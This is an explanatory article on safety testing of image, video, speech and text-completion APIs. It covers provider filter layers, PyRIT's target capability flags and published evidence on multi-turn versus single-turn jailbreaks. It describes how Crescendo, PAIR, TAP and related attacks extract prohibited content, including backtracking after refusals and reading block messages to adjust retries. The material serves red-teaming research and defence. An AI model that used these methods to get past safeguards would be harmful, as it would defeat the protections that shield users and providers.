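# Safety testing of single-request generation APIs: image, video, speech and text completion

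## The endpoints and the safety layers around them

Companies that build generative AI models sell access to them through application programming interfaces (APIs). A customer's program sends a request to a network address, called an endpoint, and receives the model's output. A chat endpoint takes a whole exchange of messages and produces the next one. Endpoints for images, video, speech and plain text completion usually answer a single request and carry nothing over to the next, so engineers loosely call them stateless.

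Providers prohibit some kinds of output and test their safeguards by red teaming, in which people or programs try to obtain prohibited content from the model under test (the target). An input that gets past the safeguards is a jailbreak. Many well-known jailbreaks for chat models build up over several turns, so they cannot be used against an endpoint that keeps no conversation history. How much protection this provides depends on what a single request can do and on the checks between the request and the output.

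### Four kinds of endpoint

*Create image*, the reference page for OpenAI's image endpoint, says that a request contains a text prompt of up to 32,000 characters. Its options set the model, the number of pictures (one to ten), their size, quality and file format, and the strictness of moderation. The response contains the picture, encoded as text, and a count of the computation used. A separate endpoint for edits also takes pictures as input. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (a system card is a provider's published account of a model's risks and safeguards) reports tests for sexual content, hate, gore, extremism, self-harm, political content, abuse and help with wrongdoing. OpenAI highlights convincing fakes of real people, places and events as the risk that grew with this version, because the pictures look more real.

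Video requests work in much the same way, but there is more in the output to check. OpenAI's video model Sora 2, which the company has since withdrawn, took a text prompt and sometimes an uploaded image, and returned a clip with synchronized sound. By March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, customers could also reuse a character across clips, extend or edit a clip, and request up to 20 seconds of video. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes how red teamers looked for the familiar categories (nudity, extremism, self-harm, gore, political persuasion) and also for misuse of a real person's likeness and content that endangers minors. Harmful content may appear in a single frame or only in the soundtrack, so OpenAI checked frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts.

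OpenAI's *Create speech* documents a text-to-speech request that contains up to 4,096 characters of text, a voice, a speed and, for one family of models, instructions about delivery. The API returns an audio file or stream. Testers have to consider both the words, which may be a threat or a fraudster's script, and the voice, which may imitate someone who never agreed to it. OpenAI addresses the voice risk before any speech request arrives by limiting callers to 13 built-in voices or a custom one. OpenAI's *Text to speech* requires a recording of the speaker's consent and a matching audio sample for a custom voice. The speech request has no moderation setting like the one in the image request.

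The text completion endpoint is the oldest of the four. It takes one free-form string as input, whereas a chat endpoint takes a list of messages. OpenAI made its final update to the interface in July 2023. The caller can also supply a suffix, and the model then fills the gap between the two pieces of text. The endpoint returns a continuation and, on request, the probabilities of the alternative tokens (words or pieces of words) at each position, as OpenAI's *Completions* explains. Testers look for the same harms as in any other text: instructions for wrongdoing, hate, sexual content and harassment.

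Text completion works one token at a time. Given the tokens so far, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The server picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until it reaches a length limit or a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole continuation x₁ … xₙ after a prompt p is therefore the product of P(xᵢ | p, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) over all i from 1 to n. Nothing in the string separates the user's words from the model's unless the caller adds labels, and the model continues whatever kind of document the string resembles.

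### One image request, layer by layer

Image endpoints have the most elaborate published safeguards, and following one request through them shows where an attack could succeed or fail.

The prompt filter comes first, and in OpenAI's system it has two parts. A language model checks the request and refuses it if it violates the company's policies. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then checks all the text and images before they reach the generator and can block the request. It also considers them in combination, since a harmless photograph and a harmless sentence may together produce a malicious edit.

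The next layer in some systems is a prompt rewriter, a language model that expands or changes the user's prompt before the generator receives it. With DALL-E 3, an earlier image model, OpenAI returned the revised prompt along with the picture, but its current GPT Image models do not return one. OpenAI's *Create image* page mentions a "prompt_rewriter" option among the settings that one file format does not support, but does not describe the option. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that goes further than rewording, using reasoning and live web search to develop a basic prompt into the final image. If the rewrite is hidden and a hostile prompt yields a harmless picture, a tester cannot tell whether a rewriter removed the prohibited part or the generator failed to draw it.

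The text encoder, a language network, then converts the prompt into a list of numerical vectors, roughly one per token. Prompts with similar meanings tend to produce similar vectors. A diffusion model, the most common design for image generators over the past few years, uses the prompt in this form.

A diffusion model starts from random noise. At each step a network takes the noisy picture together with the prompt's vectors and estimates which part of the picture is noise. The program subtracts a portion of that estimate and repeats the procedure, often for some tens of steps, until a picture remains. Most systems strengthen the influence of the prompt by making two estimates at each step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and exaggerating the difference:

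ε̂ = ε(x, ∅) + w · (ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅))

Here x is the noisy picture, c the encoded prompt, ∅ the empty prompt, ε the network's estimate of the noise, and w a weight. When w is above 1, the picture follows the prompt more closely.

Once the encoder has converted a prompt into vectors, the generator no longer uses the words. A filter that looks for forbidden words and the generator can therefore treat the same prompt quite differently, and some attacks on image endpoints exploit this mismatch. A filter built on a language model, like OpenAI's, should reduce it, because it can respond to a prompt's meaning as well as its words.

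Some image models are not diffusion models in this sense. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide explains that the GPT Image models before gpt-image-2 first produce special image tokens. This makes them more like text completion models. The generator, whatever its design, is also a kind of safety layer. OpenAI filters explicit material out of the training data, and a model tends to draw something badly if its training data contained few examples of it.

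The output filter checks the finished image. In OpenAI's system, the monitor that checked the inputs also does this, and if it finds a violation, the user receives no image. The API instead returns an error marked "moderation_blocked", which may include the stage of the block (input or output) and a coarse category such as harassment or violence. OpenAI provides these details for debugging, but a tester's program can also use them to record which layer stopped each attempt and adjust the next one.

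OpenAI ran a fixed set of prompts, written to produce prohibited images, through the whole system with GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, the larger of two models in that release. Of these prompts, 77.0% ended in a harmless picture, 21.9% were blocked, and 1.09% produced a prohibited picture that the system would have shown to the user. For sexual content, the system blocked 89.1% of prompts and 10.4% ended in a harmless picture, whereas for hate it blocked 11.9% and 87.7% ended in a harmless picture. The system therefore relies almost entirely on its filters for sexual content, while most hate prompts end in a harmless picture without a filter having to act. The weakest category was help with wrongdoing, where 2.86% of prompts led to a prohibited picture. OpenAI does not report how many of the blocks were on inputs and how many were on outputs.

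The 1.09% figure does not cover an attacker who learns from each refusal and tries again, because the prompts were fixed in advance. It also depends on the configuration OpenAI tested, and API customers can choose a "low" moderation setting that filters less strictly. A red-team result for an image endpoint is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states which setting was on.

For Sora 2, OpenAI measured only the output checks. It generated clips with a "helpful-only" version of the model, one that does not refuse, and counted how many of the unsafe clips the checks caught. The share ranged from 95.10% for violence and gore to 99.70% for self-harm. These are percentages of clips that were already unsafe, while the 1.09% is a percentage of prompts, many of which never produce an unsafe picture. Comparing them directly would make the video safeguards look far worse than the evidence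 warrants.

### An image request beside a chat request

The same image models are also available inside a conversation. OpenAI's Responses API, its main interface for chat models, lets a chat model call an image generator as a tool, and the user can follow up on the picture in the next message. The table compares such a request with a direct request to the image endpoint.

| What the field carries | Direct image request | Chat request |
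|---|---|---|
| The current instruction | One string, the prompt | A new message |
| Earlier turns | No field | Earlier messages, or the identifier of the previous response |
| The model's own past output | No field (the edits endpoint takes pictures, without the exchange that produced them) | Past replies and generated images |
| Standing rules from the developer | No separate field | A system or developer message |
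| Moderation | Strictness of the filter, "auto" or "low" | An option to receive moderation scores for input and output |
| Identity of the end user | An optional safety identifier | An optional safety identifier |
| What comes back | Image data, without a revised prompt | Text, and images if the model calls the tool |

The second and third rows matter most for conversational attacks. A direct image request has no field for earlier messages, such as an agreement, a fictional frame or a reply that the model supposedly gave. A caller can paste all of that into the prompt, which has room for 32,000 characters, but the generator then receives it as part of a description of a picture. The safety identifier lets OpenAI connect separate requests from one end user for monitoring, even though the image model has no access to the earlier ones.

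The single-request limit therefore comes from the endpoint, not the model. If gpt-image-2.5-sunburst does not produce harmful images when asked directly, a tester still knows little about how the same model behaves in a chat interface, where a user can send a second message asking for a small change to an existing picture.

### What is still on sale in December 2026

OpenAI has been closing many of these endpoints or replacing the models behind them. The dates below come from *Deprecations*, OpenAI's retirement schedule, as it stood in mid-November 2026.

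| Kind | Models | Shutdown date | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 | 12 May 2026 | GPT Image models |
| Image | gpt-image-1 | 23 October 2026 | Newer GPT Image models |
| Image | gpt-image-1-mini, gpt-image-1.5, chatgpt-image-latest | 1 December 2026 | gpt-image-2.6 models |
| Image | gpt-image-2 | 10 February 2027 | gpt-image-2.6 models |
| Video | Sora 2, Sora 2 Pro and the Videos API itself | 24 September 2026 | None |
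| Text completion | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, babbage-002, davinci-002 | 28 September 2026 | gpt-5.4-mini or gpt-5-mini |
| Speech | tts-1, tts-1-hd, gpt-4o-mini-tts | 6 January 2027 | gpt-realtime-2.1-mini |

By late November, endoflife.date, an independent tracker of product retirements, listed Sora 2, babbage-002 and davinci-002 as shut down. It has no separate entry for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but that model was also no longer on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. Researchers can therefore no longer repeat experiments on DALL-E 3 or Sora 2 through the standard API, though OpenAI says it may provide dedicated capacity for a retired model in some cases.

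Image generation is the only one of the four kinds for which OpenAI suggests a successor that still works from a single request. The current image models are GPT-Image-2.6 Flare and Sunburst. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* recommends Flare for speed and Sunburst for detail and precise edits. These models have their own system card, so the test results for version 2.5 describe the previous generation. For text completion, the suggested replacements are chat models, one of which, gpt-5-mini, was also due to close on 11 December. For speech, the replacement is a model for live spoken conversation that does not work on the speech endpoint. A customer who follows OpenAI's advice on text or speech therefore moves from single requests to conversations, and attacks that need a conversation become relevant again.

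Other companies sell the same kinds of model. Black Forest Labs is known for images, Runway and Kling for video, ElevenLabs for speech, and Google, xAI and ByteDance for both images and video. OpenAI's schedule doesn't apply to these companies, so a tester has to take the fields and retirement dates from each company's reference pages.

Other companies still offer text completion after its withdrawal at OpenAI. DeepInfra, which hosts models for others, listed an OpenAI-compatible text completion endpoint in July 2026, along with endpoints for images and speech. NanoGPT, a reseller, also keeps one for compatibility with older software, but only on a "best-effort basis", according to its *Completions* page, because some of its providers no longer support the format.

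## What "stateless" means, and what it does not

When engineers call an endpoint stateless, they usually mean that its server keeps no session from one request to the next. That alone does not stop a conversational attack, which works only if the model reads earlier turns of the same conversation, because the caller may be able to send those turns again. The word can refer to five different properties:

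- The server stores no session, so nothing carries over to the next request unless the client sends it again.
- The request has no field for earlier turns.
- The caller cannot edit the conversation history, either because there is none or because the server controls it.
- The request reuses no earlier artefact, such as a picture, clip or recording that the caller uploaded or the model generated.
- The provider keeps no record of what the account has requested.

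A narrower definition is more useful for judging conversational attacks. Under this definition, an endpoint is stateless if its output depends only on the current request and that request has no field for earlier turns.

### Chat without a stored session

Many chat APIs, such as OpenAI's Chat Completions endpoint, are stateless in the engineers' sense. A user who types an eleventh message sees one continuous conversation, but the client program has sent a separate request for each message. The eleventh request contains the ten earlier messages, the ten replies and the new message, and the model processes all of it before answering.

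Because the client supplies the conversation history, it can also alter that history, for example by deleting a refusal or inserting a reply the model never gave. A chat API that stores no session therefore tends to give an attacker more control over the history than one that keeps the conversation on the server.

*Multi-Turn Conversations*, part of the manual for Palo Alto Networks' red-teaming product, describes two kinds of chat target. For a "stateful" target, the tester's program opens a session once and sends the session's identifier with every message. For a "stateless" target, the program resends the full history on each turn. The product can run multi-turn attacks against both, so a tester can't tell from the label "stateless" alone whether such attacks apply.

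OpenAI's storage rules don't settle the question either. OpenAI distinguishes "application state", the data it stores to fulfil a request, from the logs it keeps to detect abuse. It retains no application state for image generation, image edits, speech or text completion. It also retains none for Chat Completions, except that it keeps audio replies for an hour so that a spoken conversation can continue, and may cache partly processed prompts for up to 24 hours. The cache saves computation when the same text arrives again, but it doesn't give the model any text that isn't in the request.

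OpenAI's newer Responses API, by contrast, stores each response for at least 30 days by default, and the client can refer to a stored response by its identifier. If the customer turns storage off, the client has to resend the history. The same chat endpoint can therefore be stateful or stateless in the engineers' sense, depending on one setting, and the user notices no difference.

Unlike the image endpoint, Chat Completions has a field for conversation history. This is the difference that matters for a conversational attack, and a tester who classified the two only by storage would miss it.

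A provider can still keep records of requests to a stateless endpoint. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days for all of these endpoints, and the logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers. Approved customers can have their content excluded, although OpenAI still retains an uploaded image for manual review if its scanner detects possible child sexual abuse material. Microsoft also analyses prompts and outputs on its own cloud service for patterns that suggest misuse. The generator does not read these logs, so they do not make a conversational attack possible, but the provider may be able to use them to detect someone who sends hundreds of separate requests.

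### PyRIT's two classes, and the flags that replaced them

PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source Python library for red teaming, has to make these distinctions in code because testers run the same attacks on very different systems. In older versions, a PromptTarget was anything that could receive a prompt, even a file store, and a PromptChatTarget was a PromptTarget that also let the tester set the conversation history. Microsoft's *pyrit.prompt_target.PromptChatTarget* explains that this includes "made-up conversation history", and that some attack algorithms need this control because they delete or replace messages. In its examples, Microsoft counted OpenAI's chat endpoint as a PromptChatTarget, but not the image endpoint, a generic web request or Azure's file storage.

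The split worked well enough for image endpoints but badly for systems that hold a conversation without letting the caller change it. Microsoft's assistant Copilot is the clearest case. Its server manages the conversation, so PyRIT does not resend the history and cannot inspect or alter it, as Microsoft notes in the library's class reference. PyRIT therefore treated Copilot as a plain PromptTarget, like a file store, even though a tester can talk to it for many turns.

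Microsoft's description of PromptChatTarget excludes live voice models because the caller does not send the history, but in the code the class for live voice is a PromptChatTarget. One yes-or-no category was not enough to record both whether a target holds a conversation and whether the caller can rewrite it.

Microsoft has since replaced the old check with separate capability flags, which Microsoft's *Target Capabilities* explains with worked examples. Three of them matter here:

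- Multi-turn means that the target can take part in a conversation of several turns.
- Editable history means that the caller can rewrite that conversation, including the model's own past messages.
- System prompt means that the target accepts standing instructions from a developer. PyRIT allows a tester to set these only before a conversation begins, as Microsoft's *Source code for pyrit.prompt_target.common.prompt_chat_target* shows.

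Other flags describe the input types a target accepts and the output formats it supports. Before an attack starts, PyRIT compares the attack's requirements with the target's flags and reports every missing capability in a single error. Its standard requirement for chat attacks is that the target supports both multi-turn conversations and an editable history. OpenAI's chat endpoint has all three flags above. Copilot fits the description of a multi-turn target without an editable history, a combination that the old classes could not record.

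### Flattening a conversation into one message

If a target does not support multiple turns or a system prompt, the tester can choose between two settings. RAISE, the default, produces an error when an attack needs the missing capability. ADAPT makes PyRIT rewrite the conversation to fit into a single message.

In Microsoft's example, the user asks for the capital of France, the model answers "Paris", and the user asks "And of Germany?" PyRIT combines these turns into one user message with two headings. It puts the first question and the answer, each labeled with its speaker, under "Conversation History", and the question about Germany under "Current Message". If the conversation has a system prompt, PyRIT first merges it into the user's text.

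A language model can infer from the result that the last question is about a capital city, but it does not receive "Paris" as its own reply. A chat request marks who wrote each message in a separate field, while the label in the flattened version is ordinary text that any user could have typed.

The method makes even less sense for an image generator, which would treat the transcript as the description of a picture, or for a speech endpoint, which would read it aloud, including the labels. ADAPT lets the software proceed in these cases, but it does not create a conversation for the model to process.

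PyRIT does not offer ADAPT for editable history. Microsoft describes this capability as a property of the API contract that no conversion can imitate. To edit a history, the caller needs an interface that accepts a replacement for the real one. PyRIT cannot change Copilot's history, which is stored on a server, and an image endpoint has no history to replace.

A tester can still paste an invented transcript into a flattened message, but that changes the user's text, not the messages that the interface presents to the model as the model's own. PyRIT therefore reports an error whichever setting the tester has chosen, and an image endpoint set to ADAPT still fails the standard requirement for chat attacks.

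### What PyRIT's probe can detect

The flags are declared at first, so they can be wrong. A company's own gateway may strip out some of a model's features, or a supplier may copy OpenAI's request format without supporting all of it. PyRIT therefore includes a probe that sends a minimal request for each of several capabilities, including multi-turn and system prompts. It waits up to 30 seconds for each by default and retries once after a temporary error.

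The probe marks the capability as supported if the request succeeds, which shows only that the endpoint accepted the request. An endpoint that silently ignores a system prompt passes the test for system prompts, so Microsoft calls the results an upper bound.

Microsoft's own demonstration shows the limitation. To avoid using a real network, it replaced the connection with a stand-in that returns "ok" whatever it receives. The probe then reported support for multi-turn conversations, system prompts, multi-part messages and two kinds of structured output. None of these features could have had any effect, because there was no model behind the stand-in.

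A more informative test would check the output. For a conversation, the tester could put an arbitrary detail in the first message and ask for it in the second, repeating this with different details to rule out lucky guesses. For an image endpoint, the tester could name a colour in one request and then ask for a car "in the colour I just mentioned". If the endpoint is stateless, the car should match that colour no more often than chance.

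PyRIT has no probe for editable history. It copies the value the tester declared, so the check would not catch a wrong declaration. A tester who relies on this flag should confirm by hand that a rewritten reply affects the next answer.

### Five borderline cases

A text completion endpoint meets the narrower definition, but this offers less protection than it does for images, because a caller can write an invented dialogue into the string. An attacker also loses little by flattening a dialogue into one string, since the endpoint never had separate fields for the two speakers.

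An image-edit request also meets the definition. The caller uploads the picture with the instruction, so the request contains everything the output depends on. But the picture may be one that the model produced earlier, so a caller can change a scene step by step even though the model never receives the previous instructions.

Adding a clip's identifier to a video request can make the request depend on an earlier output. In Microsoft's *OpenAI Video Target*, PyRIT asks Sora 2 for a clip of a raccoon dressed as a pirate, eating a croissant in a café. The response includes an identifier for the clip. The next request contains that identifier and a short instruction to make the stored clip look like a watercolour painting.

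This remix request has no field for earlier turns, but its output depends on something outside the request, so it is not stateless under the narrower definition. A request for a new clip from text alone is stateless under that definition. Before OpenAI closed the service, customers had 48 hours to download a clip, and OpenAI then kept it for another 30 days for abuse monitoring. A speech request with a custom voice also depends on stored data, though to a lesser degree. OpenAI stores the voice until the customer deletes it, but the voice affects how the words sound and adds no earlier instructions.

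In a realtime voice session, the connection stays open and the conversation continues on the server. OpenAI lists no application state for its realtime endpoint, but that entry describes what OpenAI retains, so it does not rule out a conversation that exists only during the session.

The last case is a chat assistant that calls an image model as a tool, which OpenAI supports in the Responses API. Even if the image model receives only one instruction, the chat model that wrote it had the whole conversation as input. A conversational attack can therefore get the chat model to send a harmful request to the image model. A tester has to state whether the target is the assistant or the image endpoint.

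The table below assumes OpenAI's default settings. The video row describes the service before it closed.

| Case | Server keeps the conversation | Field for earlier turns | Caller can edit the history | Reuses an earlier artefact | Provider keeps records | Stateless under the narrower definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New image from text | No | No | No history | No | Up to 30 days | Yes |
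| Speech, built-in voice | No | No | No history | No | Up to 30 days | Yes |
| Speech, custom voice | No | No | No history | Yes, a stored voice | Up to 30 days | No |
| Text completion | No | No | Only as text in the prompt | No | Up to 30 days | Yes |
| Image edit | No | No | No history | Yes, an uploaded picture | Up to 30 days | Yes |
| Video remix by identifier | No, only the clip | No | No history | Yes, a stored clip | 30 days after the download period | No |
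| Chat Completions | No, apart from audio replies for an hour | Yes | Yes | If the caller attaches one | Up to 30 days | No |
| Realtime voice session | Yes, during the session | No, the server holds them | Unclear: PyRIT's description and code disagree | Earlier speech in the session | Up to 30 days | No |
| Chat assistant with an image tool | Yes, at least 30 days | Yes, or an identifier | Yes, if the client resends the history | Yes, earlier pictures | Up to 30 days | No |

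## Why conversational attacks do not carry over directly

The protection an endpoint gains from having no conversation history depends on what earlier turns contribute to an attack and how many well-known attacks need them.

### Crescendo

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced Crescendo, an attack made up of harmless-looking messages. The attacker opens with a general question about a subject, asks for more about something in the answer, and moves in small steps towards content that the model would refuse to produce if asked directly. Each message refers to the model's own replies, so the attacker rarely has to name the prohibited thing. The paper compares this to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, in which agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one.

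The researchers tested the explanation on LLaMA-2 70b, an open model whose token probabilities they could inspect. To get a paragraph containing a swear word, they sent three messages: a question about the history of English profanity, a question about the history of the word, and a request for a paragraph "using it". They estimated the chance of compliance from the probability that the reply began with "Sure" rather than "I", the usual start of a refusal. With all three messages, the chance was 99.9%. Without the opening question, it fell to 17.3%. When they kept both earlier messages but referred to the word explicitly in the last one, it fell below 1%.

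The attack therefore needed both the conversation history and a last request that left the prohibited word unstated. The request could omit the word only because earlier turns had supplied it. On a stateless endpoint, "it" has nothing to refer to, so the attacker has to use the explicit wording that failed.

The researchers also rebuilt the model's last answer one sentence at a time before making the final request. Compliance became more likely as they restored more of the answer, except where a sentence mentioned that the word was controversial. Compliance still reached 100% when they left out the most influential sentence, which suggests that the accumulated text mattered more than any single phrase.

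If the target refuses, the attacker backtracks by deleting the refused question from the conversation and sending a reworded one, so the refusal is not in the target's conversation history. In ChatGPT and Gemini, the researchers did this by editing their message. Where a chat product had no such feature, they started a new chat. Crescendomation, their automated version, can backtrack up to ten times and keeps a separate history for the attacker model that includes the refused questions. Without backtracking, a misinformation task succeeded in every run against GPT-4, but an extremist manifesto task was difficult. Allowing more rounds only partly made up for the lack of backtracking.

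The researchers worked by hand and made at most four attempts per task. They obtained all ten prohibited texts they sought from GPT-4, Claude 2, Claude 3, LLaMA-2 70b and LLaMA-3 70b. Gemini Ultra produced all but one, a drug recipe. Gemini Pro produced all ten, but two triggered an output filter in Google's chat product.

In the automated tests, GPT-4 was both attacker and judge, and each task had ten runs of up to ten rounds. On 50 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark, Crescendomation succeeded in 56.2% of runs against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro. At least one of the ten runs succeeded for 98% of tasks against GPT-4 and 100% against Gemini Pro.

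LLaMA-2 70b and Claude 3 generally refused more often than the other three models on a separate set of 15 tasks. Russinovich and colleagues list the fewest turns that a successful attack needed for each of the 75 combinations of model and task. The attack never succeeded in three combinations. In 13 others the minimum was one turn, so the attacker could have obtained those texts with a single request.

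The researchers also used Crescendo to get images from ChatGPT and Gemini. Once the attack had led the chat model to write a prohibited text, they asked for a picture to go with it, sometimes adapting the request to improve the result. Both systems produced images that they would refuse to make if asked directly. The researchers show a selection of these but give no success rate. Because the request for a picture came at the end of a conversation with a chat assistant, the result does not show that Crescendo works on an image endpoint. The researchers suggest that systems without a history feature may be more resilient to it.

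### PAIR and TAP keep the history on the tester's side

Two other well-known attacks also take many steps, but the steps take place in the tester's program. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, in which one language model attacks another. The attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores the answer to decide whether it is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the score, and writes a new prompt.

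The attacker model works from the full record of earlier attempts, while the target responds to each prompt without context or history. The algorithm makes this explicit:

P ~ q_A(C), R ~ q_T(P)

The attacker samples its next prompt based on the record of earlier attempts. The target receives each prompt as the first message of a new conversation, so it samples its response based on that prompt alone.

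PAIR's record of earlier attempts is also short. By default, the program runs 30 separate streams of at most three attempts each, or up to 90 requests per goal. In a test on 100 harmful goals, with the classifier Llama Guard as judge, PAIR succeeded on 88% of goals against Vicuna, an open model, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. The success rate was 4% against Llama-2, 3% against Claude 1 and zero against Claude 2.

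*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). At each step, the attacker model writes four variations of every remaining prompt, and an evaluator model discards those that have strayed from the goal. The program sends the rest to the target, scores the answers, keeps the ten highest-scoring attempts and branches again, for up to ten levels. The attacker model keeps the conversation history in each branch, while the target receives one prompt at a time, as in PAIR.

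On the same 50 AdvBench goals, TAP succeeded against GPT-4 90% of the time with an average of 28.8 requests, while PAIR succeeded 60% of the time with 39.6. Against Claude 3 Opus, TAP reached 60% and PAIR 24%, but TAP needed about twice as many requests. When Mehrotra and colleagues removed the branching, success against GPT-4 Turbo dropped from 84% to 48%, even though they repeated the attack enough times to send more requests overall. Organising the search better on the tester's side therefore produced a large gain without giving the target any memory.

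PAIR and TAP are thus not conversational attacks on the target, although software sometimes groups them with attacks that are. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* lists TAP beside Crescendo. According to Microsoft's older PyRIT documentation, PAIR and TAP often require a target whose system prompt and history the tester can set, but the published algorithms require neither. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), a study of multi-turn jailbreaking, classes PAIR as a single-turn method because the target does not see the attack history. A tester who relied on PyRIT's categories alone could wrongly rule out both attacks for an image endpoint.

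The prompts are harder to carry over than the search loop. Chao and colleagues gave the attacker model three kinds of instruction, based on logical appeal, endorsement by an authority, and role-play. All three are designed for a target that responds to persuasion. A diffusion model has no refusal behavior for persuasion to overcome, so a tester who runs the same loop on an image endpoint has to search for a different kind of prompt.

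### What each attack needs

The table includes two simpler methods from Microsoft's list. A chunked request splits a harmful request across several turns so that no single message looks unsafe, and a fixed sequence sends prompts written in advance. The entries describe the attacks as designed for chat models. In the table, "system prompt" means a system prompt set on the target.

| Attack | Target reads earlier turns | Editable history | System prompt | Informative refusals | Instruction following |
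|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Needed | Used for backtracking; a new chat is the fallback | Not needed | Useful for rewording | Needed |
| Chunked request | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Fixed sequence in one conversation | Needed if later prompts build on earlier ones | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| PAIR | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Useful to the attacker model | Needed |
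| TAP | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Useful to the attacker model | Needed |
| Conversation flattened into one message | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

Every attack in the table needs a target that follows instructions, but only some need one that reads earlier turns. An image generator that turns a description into a picture does neither. If a chat attack fails against it, a tester may blame the lack of conversation history when the attack actually failed because the generator treated the argument or role-play as part of the description to draw.

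### From "no history" to "safer"

The case for stateless endpoints can be set out in four steps:

1. Conversational attacks work because the target reads a growing record that it helped to write.
2. A stateless endpoint reads only the current request.
3. So the mechanism behind those attacks is absent.
4. So the endpoint is safer.

If the two premises are true, the mechanism is absent, because an attack cannot exploit a record that the target never receives. The claim about safety also requires that an attacker has no other way to get the same content with similar effort.

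PAIR's results show that a lack of conversation history does not by itself protect a model. Every target in those tests answered single prompts without history, as a stateless endpoint does, yet the attack's success ranged from none of the goals for Claude 2 to 88% for Vicuna. Since no target had history, the difference must come from the models and whatever safeguards surrounded them.

If a provider offers the same model with the same filters through a chat endpoint and a single-request endpoint, the single-request endpoint should be no easier to break and may be harder. Anything an attacker can do with one request is also possible in the first message of a chat, and the chat allows attacks that need more than one message.

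In practice the filters are rarely identical. Some chat defences also use the history. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) describes several that reason over the accumulated dialogue or add up evidence of risk as it continues. A filter that checks one request at a time cannot do this, so removing the history disadvantages the defender as well as the attacker. The size of the advantage also depends on how much of the success of conversational attacks comes from the conversation itself.

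### How much does the conversation add?

A multi-turn attack gives the attacker a longer conversation history to exploit, but also more chances to succeed. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) explains that if a tester counts an attack as successful when any of N turns produces prohibited content, the fair comparison is with a single-turn attacker who gets N attempts. The paper scores only the last turn, so that each attack gets one chance.

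Many of the most striking comparisons of multi-turn and single-turn attacks do not separate the effect of conversation history from the effect of repeated attempts. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports 86% success with five turns and 35% with single-turn attempts, and attributes the gain to gradual steering and feedback. But an attacker with five turns can also revise a failed prompt four times, and PAIR makes such revisions without keeping any conversation history on the target model.

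A similar difficulty affects a test of circuit breakers, a training method meant to interrupt harmful answers as the model forms them. Earlier research found that unseen single-turn attacks succeeded against such a model 3.8% of the time on average. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports a 54.2% success rate for automated Crescendo attacks, each with up to ten turns and ten backtracks. Twenty independent requests, each with a 3.8% chance of success, would also succeed at least once about 54% of the time, so the two percentages alone cannot establish what the conversation contributed. This arithmetic doesn't explain the result, because attempts at the same goal are not independent and a single-turn attack may already include a search. The LLM scorers' jailbreak labels also sometimes differed from the researchers' own.

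In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much the search budget and the judge affect reported success. They first ran five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests, using each attack's original settings and up to 50 interactions with the target. Then they allowed at most ten interactions, with no restarts and at most three retries per turn. Finally, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded against GPT-5.

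| Attack | Original settings, own judge | At most ten interactions, own judge | At most ten interactions, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |

Chain of Attack, which can backtrack repeatedly, fell from first place to third. The smaller budget barely affected Foot-in-the-Door, but the stricter judging eliminated almost all its successes. Crescendo changed least, and under the combined controls it was the strongest attack on the other three models tested, with a 67.3% success rate against GPT-4o.

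Zhang and colleagues did not include single-turn attacks, so their experiment cannot show whether the attacks needed the target to keep the conversation history. It does show that a large part of some headline figures came from extra search or lenient judging. The two attacks that held up best, Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each prompt in response to the conversation so far, while the other three plan their prompts in advance. This suggests that adapting the prompts matters, but a tester's program can do that even if the target keeps no history.

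Two studies compare single-turn and multi-turn attacks more directly and find little general advantage for multi-turn attacks. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained an attacker model to manipulate a tool-using AI agent, once with a single message and once with up to three turns. On the hardest tasks, peak success during training was 73.1% for the single-turn attacker and 77.4% for the multi-turn attacker. The single-turn attacker was allowed more text, but its prompts ended up only about 70 tokens long.

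In *APort Vault* (2026), attackers tried to make an AI agent carry out a payment it had no permission to make. At the middle difficulty levels, attacks built around forged receipts succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. Success rates for the other categories of attack hardly changed. Attacks that claimed authority, for example, succeeded 5 times in roughly 18,000 single-turn attempts and 13 times in a similar number of multi-turn attempts. Averaging all the categories together would have made the increase look like a general effect of conversation. Both studies concern agents that take actions, so their numbers may not apply to chat models that write prohibited text.

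Other research supports the view that the conversation history itself helps attacks succeed. *SoK* (2026), a systematic review of multi-turn jailbreaks, compares gradual escalation with persistence, in which the attacker repeats the same request with minor rewording. Escalation did better in conversations of similar length, so extra queries alone cannot explain the difference. This suggests that the order and content of the turns matter.

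*MultiBreak* (2026) also gives each attack one attempt and finds that the advantage of multi-turn conversations grows with the number of turns. This evidence is limited because the benchmark groups its conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak required, so the longest ones may involve requests that were unusually hard to get fulfilled in one turn.

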